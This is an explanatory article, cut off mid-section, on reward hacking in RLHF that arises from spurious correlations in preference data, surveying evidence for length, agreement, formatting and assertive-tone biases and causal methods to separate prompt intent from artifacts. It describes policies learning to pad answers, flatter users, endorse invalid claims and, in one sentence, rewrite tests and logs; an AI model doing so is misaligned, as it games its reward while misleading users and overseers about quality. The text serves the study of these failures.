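# Spurious correlations in preference data as a cause of reward hacking

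## How do preference labels become a reward, and what does it mean to hack it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, which gets a model to answer questions at all, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem. RLHF covers style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

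The reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. If longer answers tended to win the comparisons, the model may score answers higher for being long, and training then produces longer answers instead of better ones. Reward hacking means increasing the learned reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. One cause is a spurious correlation in the preference data, which is an association between a feature of an answer and its label that does not reflect the quality the label is meant to record.

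Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia? Just the name, please." One reply is "Canberra". Another, eighty words long, opens with praise for the question, mentions Sydney and Melbourne, names Canberra in the third sentence and ends with an offer of further help. Both are correct, but only the short one does what the user asked for (the *prompt intent*). The padding is an *artifact*, a feature that can influence a label without serving the prompt intent. Formatting and flattery can be artifacts too.

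### From labels to a score

The two replies and a label marking which one an annotator judged better make up a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which both replies come from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, and human labellers choose between them.

A label records a winner and nothing else. To get from many such labels to a score, RLHF assumes that every reply has a hidden reward and that its chance of winning depends on how far its reward lies above the other's. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

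$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the replies, $r$ is the reward, and the left side is the probability that $y_1$ wins. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt.

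Developers then choose the reward model's parameters to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the preference pairs. A pair in which the model puts the winner two points ahead adds about 0.13 to the sum, and a pair in which it puts the winner two points behind adds about 2.13. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

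Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that if that last layer is linear and the features feeding it stay fixed, the procedure amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. The regression doesn't distinguish legitimate features from artifacts. If an annotator picked the padded Canberra reply, raising that reply's score lowers the loss, whether the increase comes from its length, its politeness or its mention of Sydney.

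The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one set of hidden rewards. If one person finds the padded reply friendly and another finds it tiresome, the model treats their disagreement as noise. Liu, Shi and Sun regard this as a separate open problem, since it leaves unclear whose preferences the fitted reward describes.

### Training a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that developers train, or whose outputs they select, to score well under the reward model. Policy training usually maximizes

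$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of replies, and there is little reason to trust its scores on replies very different from those.

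This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the optimal policy gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. On the right, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that reply under the reference policy, $r(x,y)$ is its learned reward, $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to $x$ add up to one. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by an exponential function of the reward.

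A small calculation gives a feel for the exponential. Pretend the two Canberra replies are the only ones possible, that the reference policy gives the short one 60% of the time, and that the reward model scores the padded one a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy pads 64% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it pads 83% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ practically always. The reward model's mistake is the same size in all three cases. (Real training only approximates this optimum, often with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that changes the model in small steps.)

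Best-of-N reaches a similar result without training the policy. It samples N replies, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the toy case it returns the padded reply unless all N samples are short, so the chance of a padded reply rises from 40% at N = 1 to 87% at N = 4 and 99.97% at N = 16. The KL divergence from the reference policy grows slowly, as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is exact when no two replies tie. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to N = 60,000, where the formula gives only about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). They also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

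Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the equation for the optimal policy to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels between two replies to the same prompt, then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy.

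### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming and reward tampering among the synonyms and near-synonyms for reward hacking. The survey grades reward hacking by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as verbosity and flattery up to the tests and logs that an agent can rewrite. The padded Canberra reply is a surface-level case.

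The formal definitions all compare a proxy (here the learned reward) with a true reward that nobody observes, but they differ on what counts as hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that genuinely differ can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Nearly every reward anyone would use is therefore hackable in principle, which makes the definition less helpful for identifying cases where something has gone wrong.

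Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as optimizing the exact negative of the true reward, which would also lower true reward but was never a reasonable proxy. Their plainest example is a traffic simulator with average speed as the proxy. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

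They also tested a language model, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimizing the proxy with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, a clear instance of hacking by their standard. Adding the usual KL penalty, at its best-tuned setting, prevented the hacking and gave a true reward of 16.81.

A policy that pads every reply may also become more accurate in training. It may well then perform better overall than its base policy, in which case Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. The padding still counts as reward hacking in the broader sense, because it raised the score without giving users anything they wanted. The broader sense seems better suited to studying artifacts, since a single training run can improve some behaviors while hacking the reward through others.

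 A run can, for instance, raise accuracy on hard questions and pad the answers to easy ones.

Hacking also differs from ordinary model error. If the reward model scores the padded Canberra reply one point too high, that error exists even if nobody trains a policy, and it can be measured on a fixed pair given the correct scores. It becomes hacking once optimization raises the share of such replies. The error is $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - u(x,y)$, the learned reward minus the true utility. Its average over the collected pairs can be close to zero, but a procedure that searches for the highest $\hat r$ will tend to find replies where $e$ is large and positive. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that the optimized policy may produce replies that were rare or absent in the preference data, so good accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good behaviour on this new distribution.

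Many errors in a reward model are harmless, and some help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on which replies gain probability during training. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. If the reward model scores "Sydney" at −3 when it deserves −5, the error is generally harmless, because a reply that scores below the policy's initial average does not gain probability anyway. An error on a reply that the starting policy almost never gives is also harmless, though the longer training runs, the rarer that reply has to be for the paper's guarantee to hold. If the policy often answers "a city in the south-east", scoring this mediocre reply too low can help by keeping training from stalling on it. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models,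 accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm typically predicted the result of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Gao and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of the harmful kind. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The labels followed the gold score exactly, so they contained no annotator bias such as a preference for long answers. Reward hacking can therefore occur without biased labels, and removing the bias would not necessarily end it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the rise and fall as established and studies how the permitted KL divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used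 to train the reward model. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same kind of curve to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### The causal vocabulary

Counting how often longer replies win cannot show whether length caused them to win. Liu, Shi and Sun give a real example in which someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's reply, which was both longer and correct. Its length, accuracy or cautious tone could each explain the label.

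The candidate explanations can be drawn as causal graphs, which are diagrams with variables as nodes and arrows for direct influence, where no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. For the South African pair, arrows could run from the model that wrote the reply to the reply's length and correctness, and from correctness to the label. The explanations differ on whether an arrow also runs from length to the label.

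In this graph, the model that writes the replies is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. A stronger model may write replies that are both longer and more accurate. Longer replies will then win more often even if annotators ignore length.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Extra length may win the vote by making a reply look more thorough. It may also win the vote by adding facts, which are a good reason to prefer the reply when the user wanted an explanation. A remedy that removes every influence of length would remove this legitimate one too.

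*Observation*, written $P(\text{label} \mid \text{length})$, means looking at existing replies and noting that the longer ones won, say, 70% of the time. *Intervention*, written $P(\text{label} \mid do(\text{length}))$, means changing only the length, for example by padding the reply "Canberra", and asking for a new label. The two probabilities can differ widely when there is a confounder, such as the quality of the model, because padding a reply doesn't improve the model that wrote it.

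A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. For example, would the padded Canberra reply still have won if it had been short, with the same annotator on the same occasion? Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers approximate the comparison with a counterfactual pair, two versions of a reply that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. This is difficult with text because cutting the padding also changes the tone.

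The last term is *d-separation*, a rule for using a graph to tell which variables should be statistically independent once certain others are known. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on robust reward models, bases its method on this rule. Two variables can be linked by paths, whose arrows may point in either direction. Knowing a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point to. A collider blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something it influences, is known. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated and therefore independent given what is known.

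Suppose annotators care only about correctness. The only path from length to the label then runs back to the writing model, forward to correctness, and on to the label. Knowing the correctness of both replies blocks this path, so length should not predict the label among pairs whose replies are equally correct. If the longer reply still wins well over half of these pairs, the graph is missing something, perhaps an arrow from length to the label. Adding that arrow makes the label a collider, because both length and correctness now affect it. A short reply that won despite its length was probably correct, so brevity and correctness can look linked among winning replies even if they are unrelated in the full data.

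The reverse inference, from independence in the data to a missing arrow, requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues state explicitly. It rules out influences that happen to cancel each other out. If half the annotators liked padding and the other half disliked it equally, length would show no overall association with the label, even though it influenced every vote.

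## Which features do preference labels favour besides a good answer to the prompt?

Preference labels tend to favour replies that are long, agree with the user, use lists and bold type, and sound confident. The simplest evidence is a count of how often a feature appears in winning and losing replies. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for several public datasets, three of which appear in the table below. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two language models the same question and vote for the better answer. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 also wrote. UltraFeedback is a training dataset labelled by GPT-4.

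| Feature (winners / losers) | Chatbot Arena, human voters | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Replies with bold type | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| Replies with lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Replies with emojis | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |

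These counts hold nothing else fixed. A longer winner may also have been more accurate.

### Length

Winning replies on Chatbot Arena were 20% longer on average than losing ones. Some of that gap could come from stronger models writing more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by the group that ran the site, tries to remove this explanation by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

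$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the differences in style between their replies, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each style feature. The length feature is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. Replies of 40 and 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) therefore differ by 0.33, while replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. A further normalization makes the weights comparable.

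In LMSYS's regression, length got a weight of 0.249, so between two equally strong models, one extra unit of normalized length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Controlling for length and formatting together moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th on the leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. The regression controls for a model's average quality but not for the quality of each reply, and a model may write more when it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make a reply both longer and better.

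Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, instructed GPT-4 to answer in different ways and had it judge each version against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them. But three copies of the same answer pasted together won less than 50% of the time, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information in a reply, which they estimate with a measure of entropy.

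People also seem to favour longer replies. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers' quality ratings rose with length until the replies became repetitive.

Users don't always want extra information, though. The padded Canberra reply mentions Sydney and Melbourne when the user asked for one name. Hu and colleagues count information as part of quality, so their experiment can't separate helpful detail from informative padding.

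People also judged some of the comparisons, and they preferred the concise answers to AlpacaEval's reference answers only 10.8% of the time. When the references were in the same word range as the concise answers, the figure rose to 29.6%. Much of the concise answers' disadvantage was therefore associated with the difference in length, although writing a reference to a set word count can also change its quality, as the paper acknowledges.

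These figures bear on the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for response length. The concise answers score 35.2% on this measure, and Hu and colleagues treat the distance from 10.8% as a sign that the adjustment is unreliable. That seems unfair, since the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length, and the 10.8% includes it. The length-matched 29.6% is a better comparison, and the adjusted rate is about 6 points above it. For answers that GPT-4 wrote under a prompt asking for relevance, logic and detail, the adjusted rate is about 10 points below the length-matched rate among people (49.4% against 58.9%). So the adjustment may still be too harsh on long replies that deserve to win.

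### Agreement with the user

The best-known study of whether human labels favour agreement with the user is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The study used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset for which Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

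With the other features equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by up to about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred. GPT-4 judged whether features were equal, so if it missed a factual error, the regression treats the two replies as equally truthful.

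In a second test, crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. The test covered 266 misconceptions, and five people judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. Sharma and colleagues had selected each persuasive reply from 4,096 samples, so it was probably more convincing than an ordinary model's reply. The test still shows that people can pick a false reply over a true one, which the regression on existing pairs only suggested.

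The regression doesn't separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, and agreement is often right. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the best reply agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid before looking at the labels. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to grade each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. When they tested the grading procedure against human judgments, it matched the majority verdict on 275 of 299 replies.

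In three datasets of human judgments, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The replies in the remaining pairs were tied on agreeableness. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Excluding ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

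Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, since a user who makes a valid factual claim should get agreement. On such claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 on Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement would be a mistake, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by 2.3. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

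Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that annotators generally like flattery. They suggest that the annotator's role matters, since Chatbot Arena voters pick what they personally like, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagine having written the request. Their comparison doesn't control for length or other aspects of quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were again small.

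If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the labels will rightly favour responses that agree with them, but a model trained on those labels may learn to favour agreement even when a claim is invalid.

In most of these datasets, the annotator has no personal stake in the answer. Cheng and colleagues studied people who did have one in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers 11 models and 2,405 participants. In two of its experiments, participants received responses about an interpersonal conflict from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

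These experiments did not hold quality fixed, and if anything the non-sycophantic model's replies seem to have been better. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which a good adviser would probably do, yet participants rated them higher. Participants gave ratings rather than choosing between pairs of replies, but they were in much the same position as users who give feedback to a company on its own model.

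### Formatting

Lists and bold type were more common among winners in all three datasets in the table. On Chatbot Arena, though, most of their apparent effect disappears when length is controlled for. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, lists had a weight of 0.111, bold type 0.056 and headers 0.044. Adding length to the regression cut these to 0.031, 0.019 and 0.024. A weight of 0.031 moves an even contest from 50% to just under 51%. Long replies tend to have more lists, so if the regression leaves out length, the weight on lists includes some of what length explains.

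Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. For each kind of formatting, they collected 200 replies that contained it, made a version of each without it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two. With ties counted as half a win, the version with bold type won 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. A judge with no preference would be near 50%. Because both versions have the same content, this is much stronger evidence than the counts. These verdicts may not all be mistakes, since a list of cooking steps is easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph, and a user might reasonably prefer it.

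The paper did not run this test on people, so the human evidence on formatting remains observational. The paper interprets its counts as showing that GPT-4 favours emojis and people don't. The human gap is tiny (0.73% against 0.62%), but it points the same way as GPT-4's, and it's hard to conclude much because so few replies contained emojis.

LMArena (now Arena) noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so its 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment to the earlier regression. The same caveat applies because, as Arena warns, positive sentiment and good answers may simply go together.

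### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues found that replies rated as more assertive also tended to be rated as better overall, with a correlation of 0.68. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave the two ratings. The replies came from models given hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. The tasks were summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

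That correlation could reflect causation in either direction, as they point out, because a good answer may strike people as more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, refusal lowered overall ratings more than any other error, so some of the penalty for caution may be a penalty for refusing.

Their data on factual errors are more informative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check Google or Wikipedia, marked whether each reply contained an error. The researchers then checked 300 replies themselves. The share of replies with a factual error, excluding refusals, was as follows.

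| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the replies became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. The cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain their lower error rate. The authors knew what they were testing and don't consider their own labels unbiased, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

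An annotator who believes a false statement has no reason to mark the reply down for it. Factual errors had little weight in the overall ratings anyway. The crowdworkers also had trouble judging different aspects of quality separately. They reported more factual errors in replies that had been written for a different prompt, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement less true.

### Human and model judges

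Language models now label many preference datasets, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their counts that GPT-4 usually favours length and formatting more than people do. On AlpacaEval, the responses GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer than those it rejected, compared with 20% for human voters on Chatbot Arena, and the gap in bold type was far larger.

Part of that difference probably comes from how AlpacaEval works. It compares each model's answers with GPT-4's reference answers, which average 363 words. Many of the 258 models in the data were much weaker than GPT-4, so these long reference answers must have won many of the comparisons. Even a judge that ignored length would produce a large gap. The other GPT-4 dataset, UltraFeedback, has a length gap of only 13%. There GPT-4 first scored each reply separately for following instructions, truthfulness,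 honesty and helpfulness, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may have reduced the bias.

When people and GPT-4 judged the same answers in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured detailed answers over concise ones no more than people did. Detailed answers won 61.6% of the time with people and 65.8% with GPT-4, while concise answers won 10.8% and 16.0%, a gap of about 51 points for people and 50 for GPT-4. Their verdicts on individual prompts can still differ. For example, when the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a rambling answer of more than 500 words, while the human judges picked a shorter one.

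Human and language-model judges both have trouble with factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later paper, reports that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Replacing people with a model judge would therefore not reliably remove these biases.

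A model judge's written instructions are a source of bias that is easier to change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a model judge to reward agreement when it turned them into grading criteria. A small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately more often than one trained on criteria that played them down, by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

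### What label statistics cannot show

Longer replies can win 600 of 1,000 preference pairs even if annotators ignore length. For example, only the longer reply might be correct in 400 pairs, only the shorter one in 200, and the two might be equally good in the other 400. Annotators would split those last 400 evenly, so the longer reply would win 400 + 200 = 600 times.

In another version, length is unrelated to correctness. The longer reply is the only correct one in 300 pairs and the shorter one in another 300, and annotators always choose the correct reply. In the 400 equal pairs, they pick the longer reply three times out of four. The longer reply therefore wins 300 + 300 = 600 times, the same as in the first version, but padding a reply would now gain many votes, whereas before it would have gained none.

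Only the 400 equal pairs show whether annotators favour length. In those pairs, the longer reply wins 50% of the time in the first version and 75% in the second. Finding such pairs requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on length. LMSYS used the average strength of each model, which is a poor guide to the quality of a single reply. Sharma and colleagues used feature labels from GPT-4, which has biases of its own. They checked for hidden confounders by dropping features from the regression and fitting it again, and agreement with the user stayed among the strongest predictors. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on any one feature they measured, but this check can't rule out a confounder they didn't measure.

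Editing one feature of the reply and asking for a new label avoids much of this difficulty, provided the edit changes nothing else. The formatting test on GPT-4 comes close to meeting that condition. For human judges, the hidden instructions about tone were a partial version of such an edit, but they also changed how much the models said and how often the models were wrong.

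## How does a causal graph separate prompt intent from artifacts?

A causal graph separates prompt intent from artifacts by assumption, because whoever draws it decides what an artifact may depend on. In the RRM paper, Liu and colleagues define an artifact as anything about the replies that a reader could notice without seeing the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a component of the reply that is independent of the prompt. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) let the analyst name the feature that shouldn't matter, and define what it means for a score not to depend on it.

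### Signal and artifact as causes of the label

In the RRM graph, arrows run from the prompt $X$ and the two replies $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to a *contextual signal* $S$, a number measuring how much better one reply meets the prompt's need than the other. Arrows run from the replies alone to a *context-free artifact* $A$, a number that reflects length, bold type, bullet points and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:". An arrow also runs from $S$ to the preference label $C$. There may be one from $A$ to $C$ too, but Liu and colleagues want the reward model to behave as if there were not.

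In the Canberra example, the padded reply is eighty words long regardless of the prompt, so its length belongs to $A$. Its failure to give "just the name" can be identified only by reading the prompt, so that failure belongs to $S$.

Liu and colleagues assume that $S$ and $A$ together carry everything that bears on the label:

$$P(C \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = P(C \mid S, A)$$

The RRM definition doesn't require a list of artifacts, since $A$ stands for all of them at once. The drawback is that some aspects of quality can also be judged without the prompt. A reader can tell that a reply is full of spelling mistakes, or that it wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, without knowing the question. These errors look like artifacts under the definition, although most people would want a reward model to notice them.

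If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, the graph implies that the artifact and the label are independent given $S$, and also given the two replies. But if $A$ is an exact function of the replies, it can't vary once they are fixed, so the second independence holds whether or not the arrow exists. (Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their proofs by adding random noise to $A$.) Independence given $S$ is the informative condition, but $S$ is unobserved.

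An artifact in this graph can still be correlated with the prompt. For example, prompts that ask for essays get long replies, even though anyone can measure a reply's length without seeing the prompt.

### Intent and artifact as causes of the reply

The causal graph in CARP, a method from Lu and colleagues, describes how a reply comes about. The prompt $X$ contains a hidden intent $W$. Both $W$ and an artifact $Z$ cause the reply $Y$. Lu and colleagues assume that $Z$ is independent of both $W$ and $X$. The outcome $R$ is the reward model, and they aim to strengthen the arrow from $W$ to $R$.

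They also assume that intent and artifact add up. If $y_{ij}$ is the embedding of the $j$-th reply to prompt $i$ (a list of numbers that represents the text), then

$$y_{ij} = f(w_i) + g(z_{ij})$$

where $f(w_i)$ is the contribution of the intent and $g(z_{ij})$ that of the artifact. For any given intent, the artifact's contribution averages to zero. If one model pads its replies and another is terse, averaging over many replies to the same prompt should therefore cancel these habits and leave the intent.

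The intent $w_i$ has no index for the reply, because both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$y_{i1} - y_{i2} = g(z_{i1}) - g(z_{i2})$$

Taken literally, this definition makes every difference between two replies to one prompt an artifact, including the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. The RRM graph avoids this problem because $S$ measures how well the replies meet the need, whereas $W$ is the need itself.

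Lu and colleagues score each reply by how well a separate model can reconstruct the prompt's embedding from it. On 300 test pairs, the score was higher for the preferred reply than for a padded or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. It was higher for the preferred reply than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds information the labels lack. It also means that the score alone is of little use for predicting which of two ordinary replies people will prefer.

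### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues studied text classifiers rather than reward models. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and its prediction changes when someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". An analyst who thinks sentiment shouldn't matter would want the prediction to stay the same.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the same idea to rewards. Let $T$ be a prompt together with a reply, let $Z$ be the feature that shouldn't matter, and let $T(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A reward $r$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

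$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The graph behind this definition divides the text into parts by how they relate causally to $Z$ and the label. Suppose $Z$ is length. The name "Canberra" is in the reply at any length, so $Z$ doesn't influence it. The offer of further help is there only because the reply is long, and it presumably doesn't affect the annotator. The remarks about Sydney and Melbourne also depend on the extra length, but they may affect the annotator's choice. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant score can depend only on the parts that $Z$ doesn't influence, which excludes both the offer of help and the remarks about Sydney and Melbourne. Wang and colleagues add a true reward, which influences the label, and an arrow directly from $Z$ to the label because human labels are often biased.

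This approach doesn't depend on a general claim about what artifacts are like, but the analyst has to name and measure each one, which the RRM graph doesn't require.

Counterfactual pairs that differ only in length are hard to make, so Wang and colleagues use a consequence that can be checked in ordinary data, which is that the reward should be statistically independent of $Z$. Veitch and colleagues derived this consequence under assumptions that preference data may well violate.

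In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, only the longer reply was correct in 400 pairs and only the shorter one in 200. If both were correct in the rest, then 80% of the longer replies and 60% of the shorter ones were correct. A score that depends only on correctness is invariant to length, but it would still be higher on average for the longer replies. Forcing the score to be independent of length would mean marking down long replies until the two averages matched. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than it needs to when a common cause links $Z$ to the legitimate part of the text. The strength of the model that wrote the replies can be such a common cause.

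### Misattributed and biased labels

The word "spurious" covers two different situations. In *misattribution*, annotators follow quality and the reward model wrongly credits length for the win. With *biased labels*, length sways the annotators themselves. An equation of the same form as LMSYS's style adjustment shows the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta u + \gamma\, \Delta a)$$

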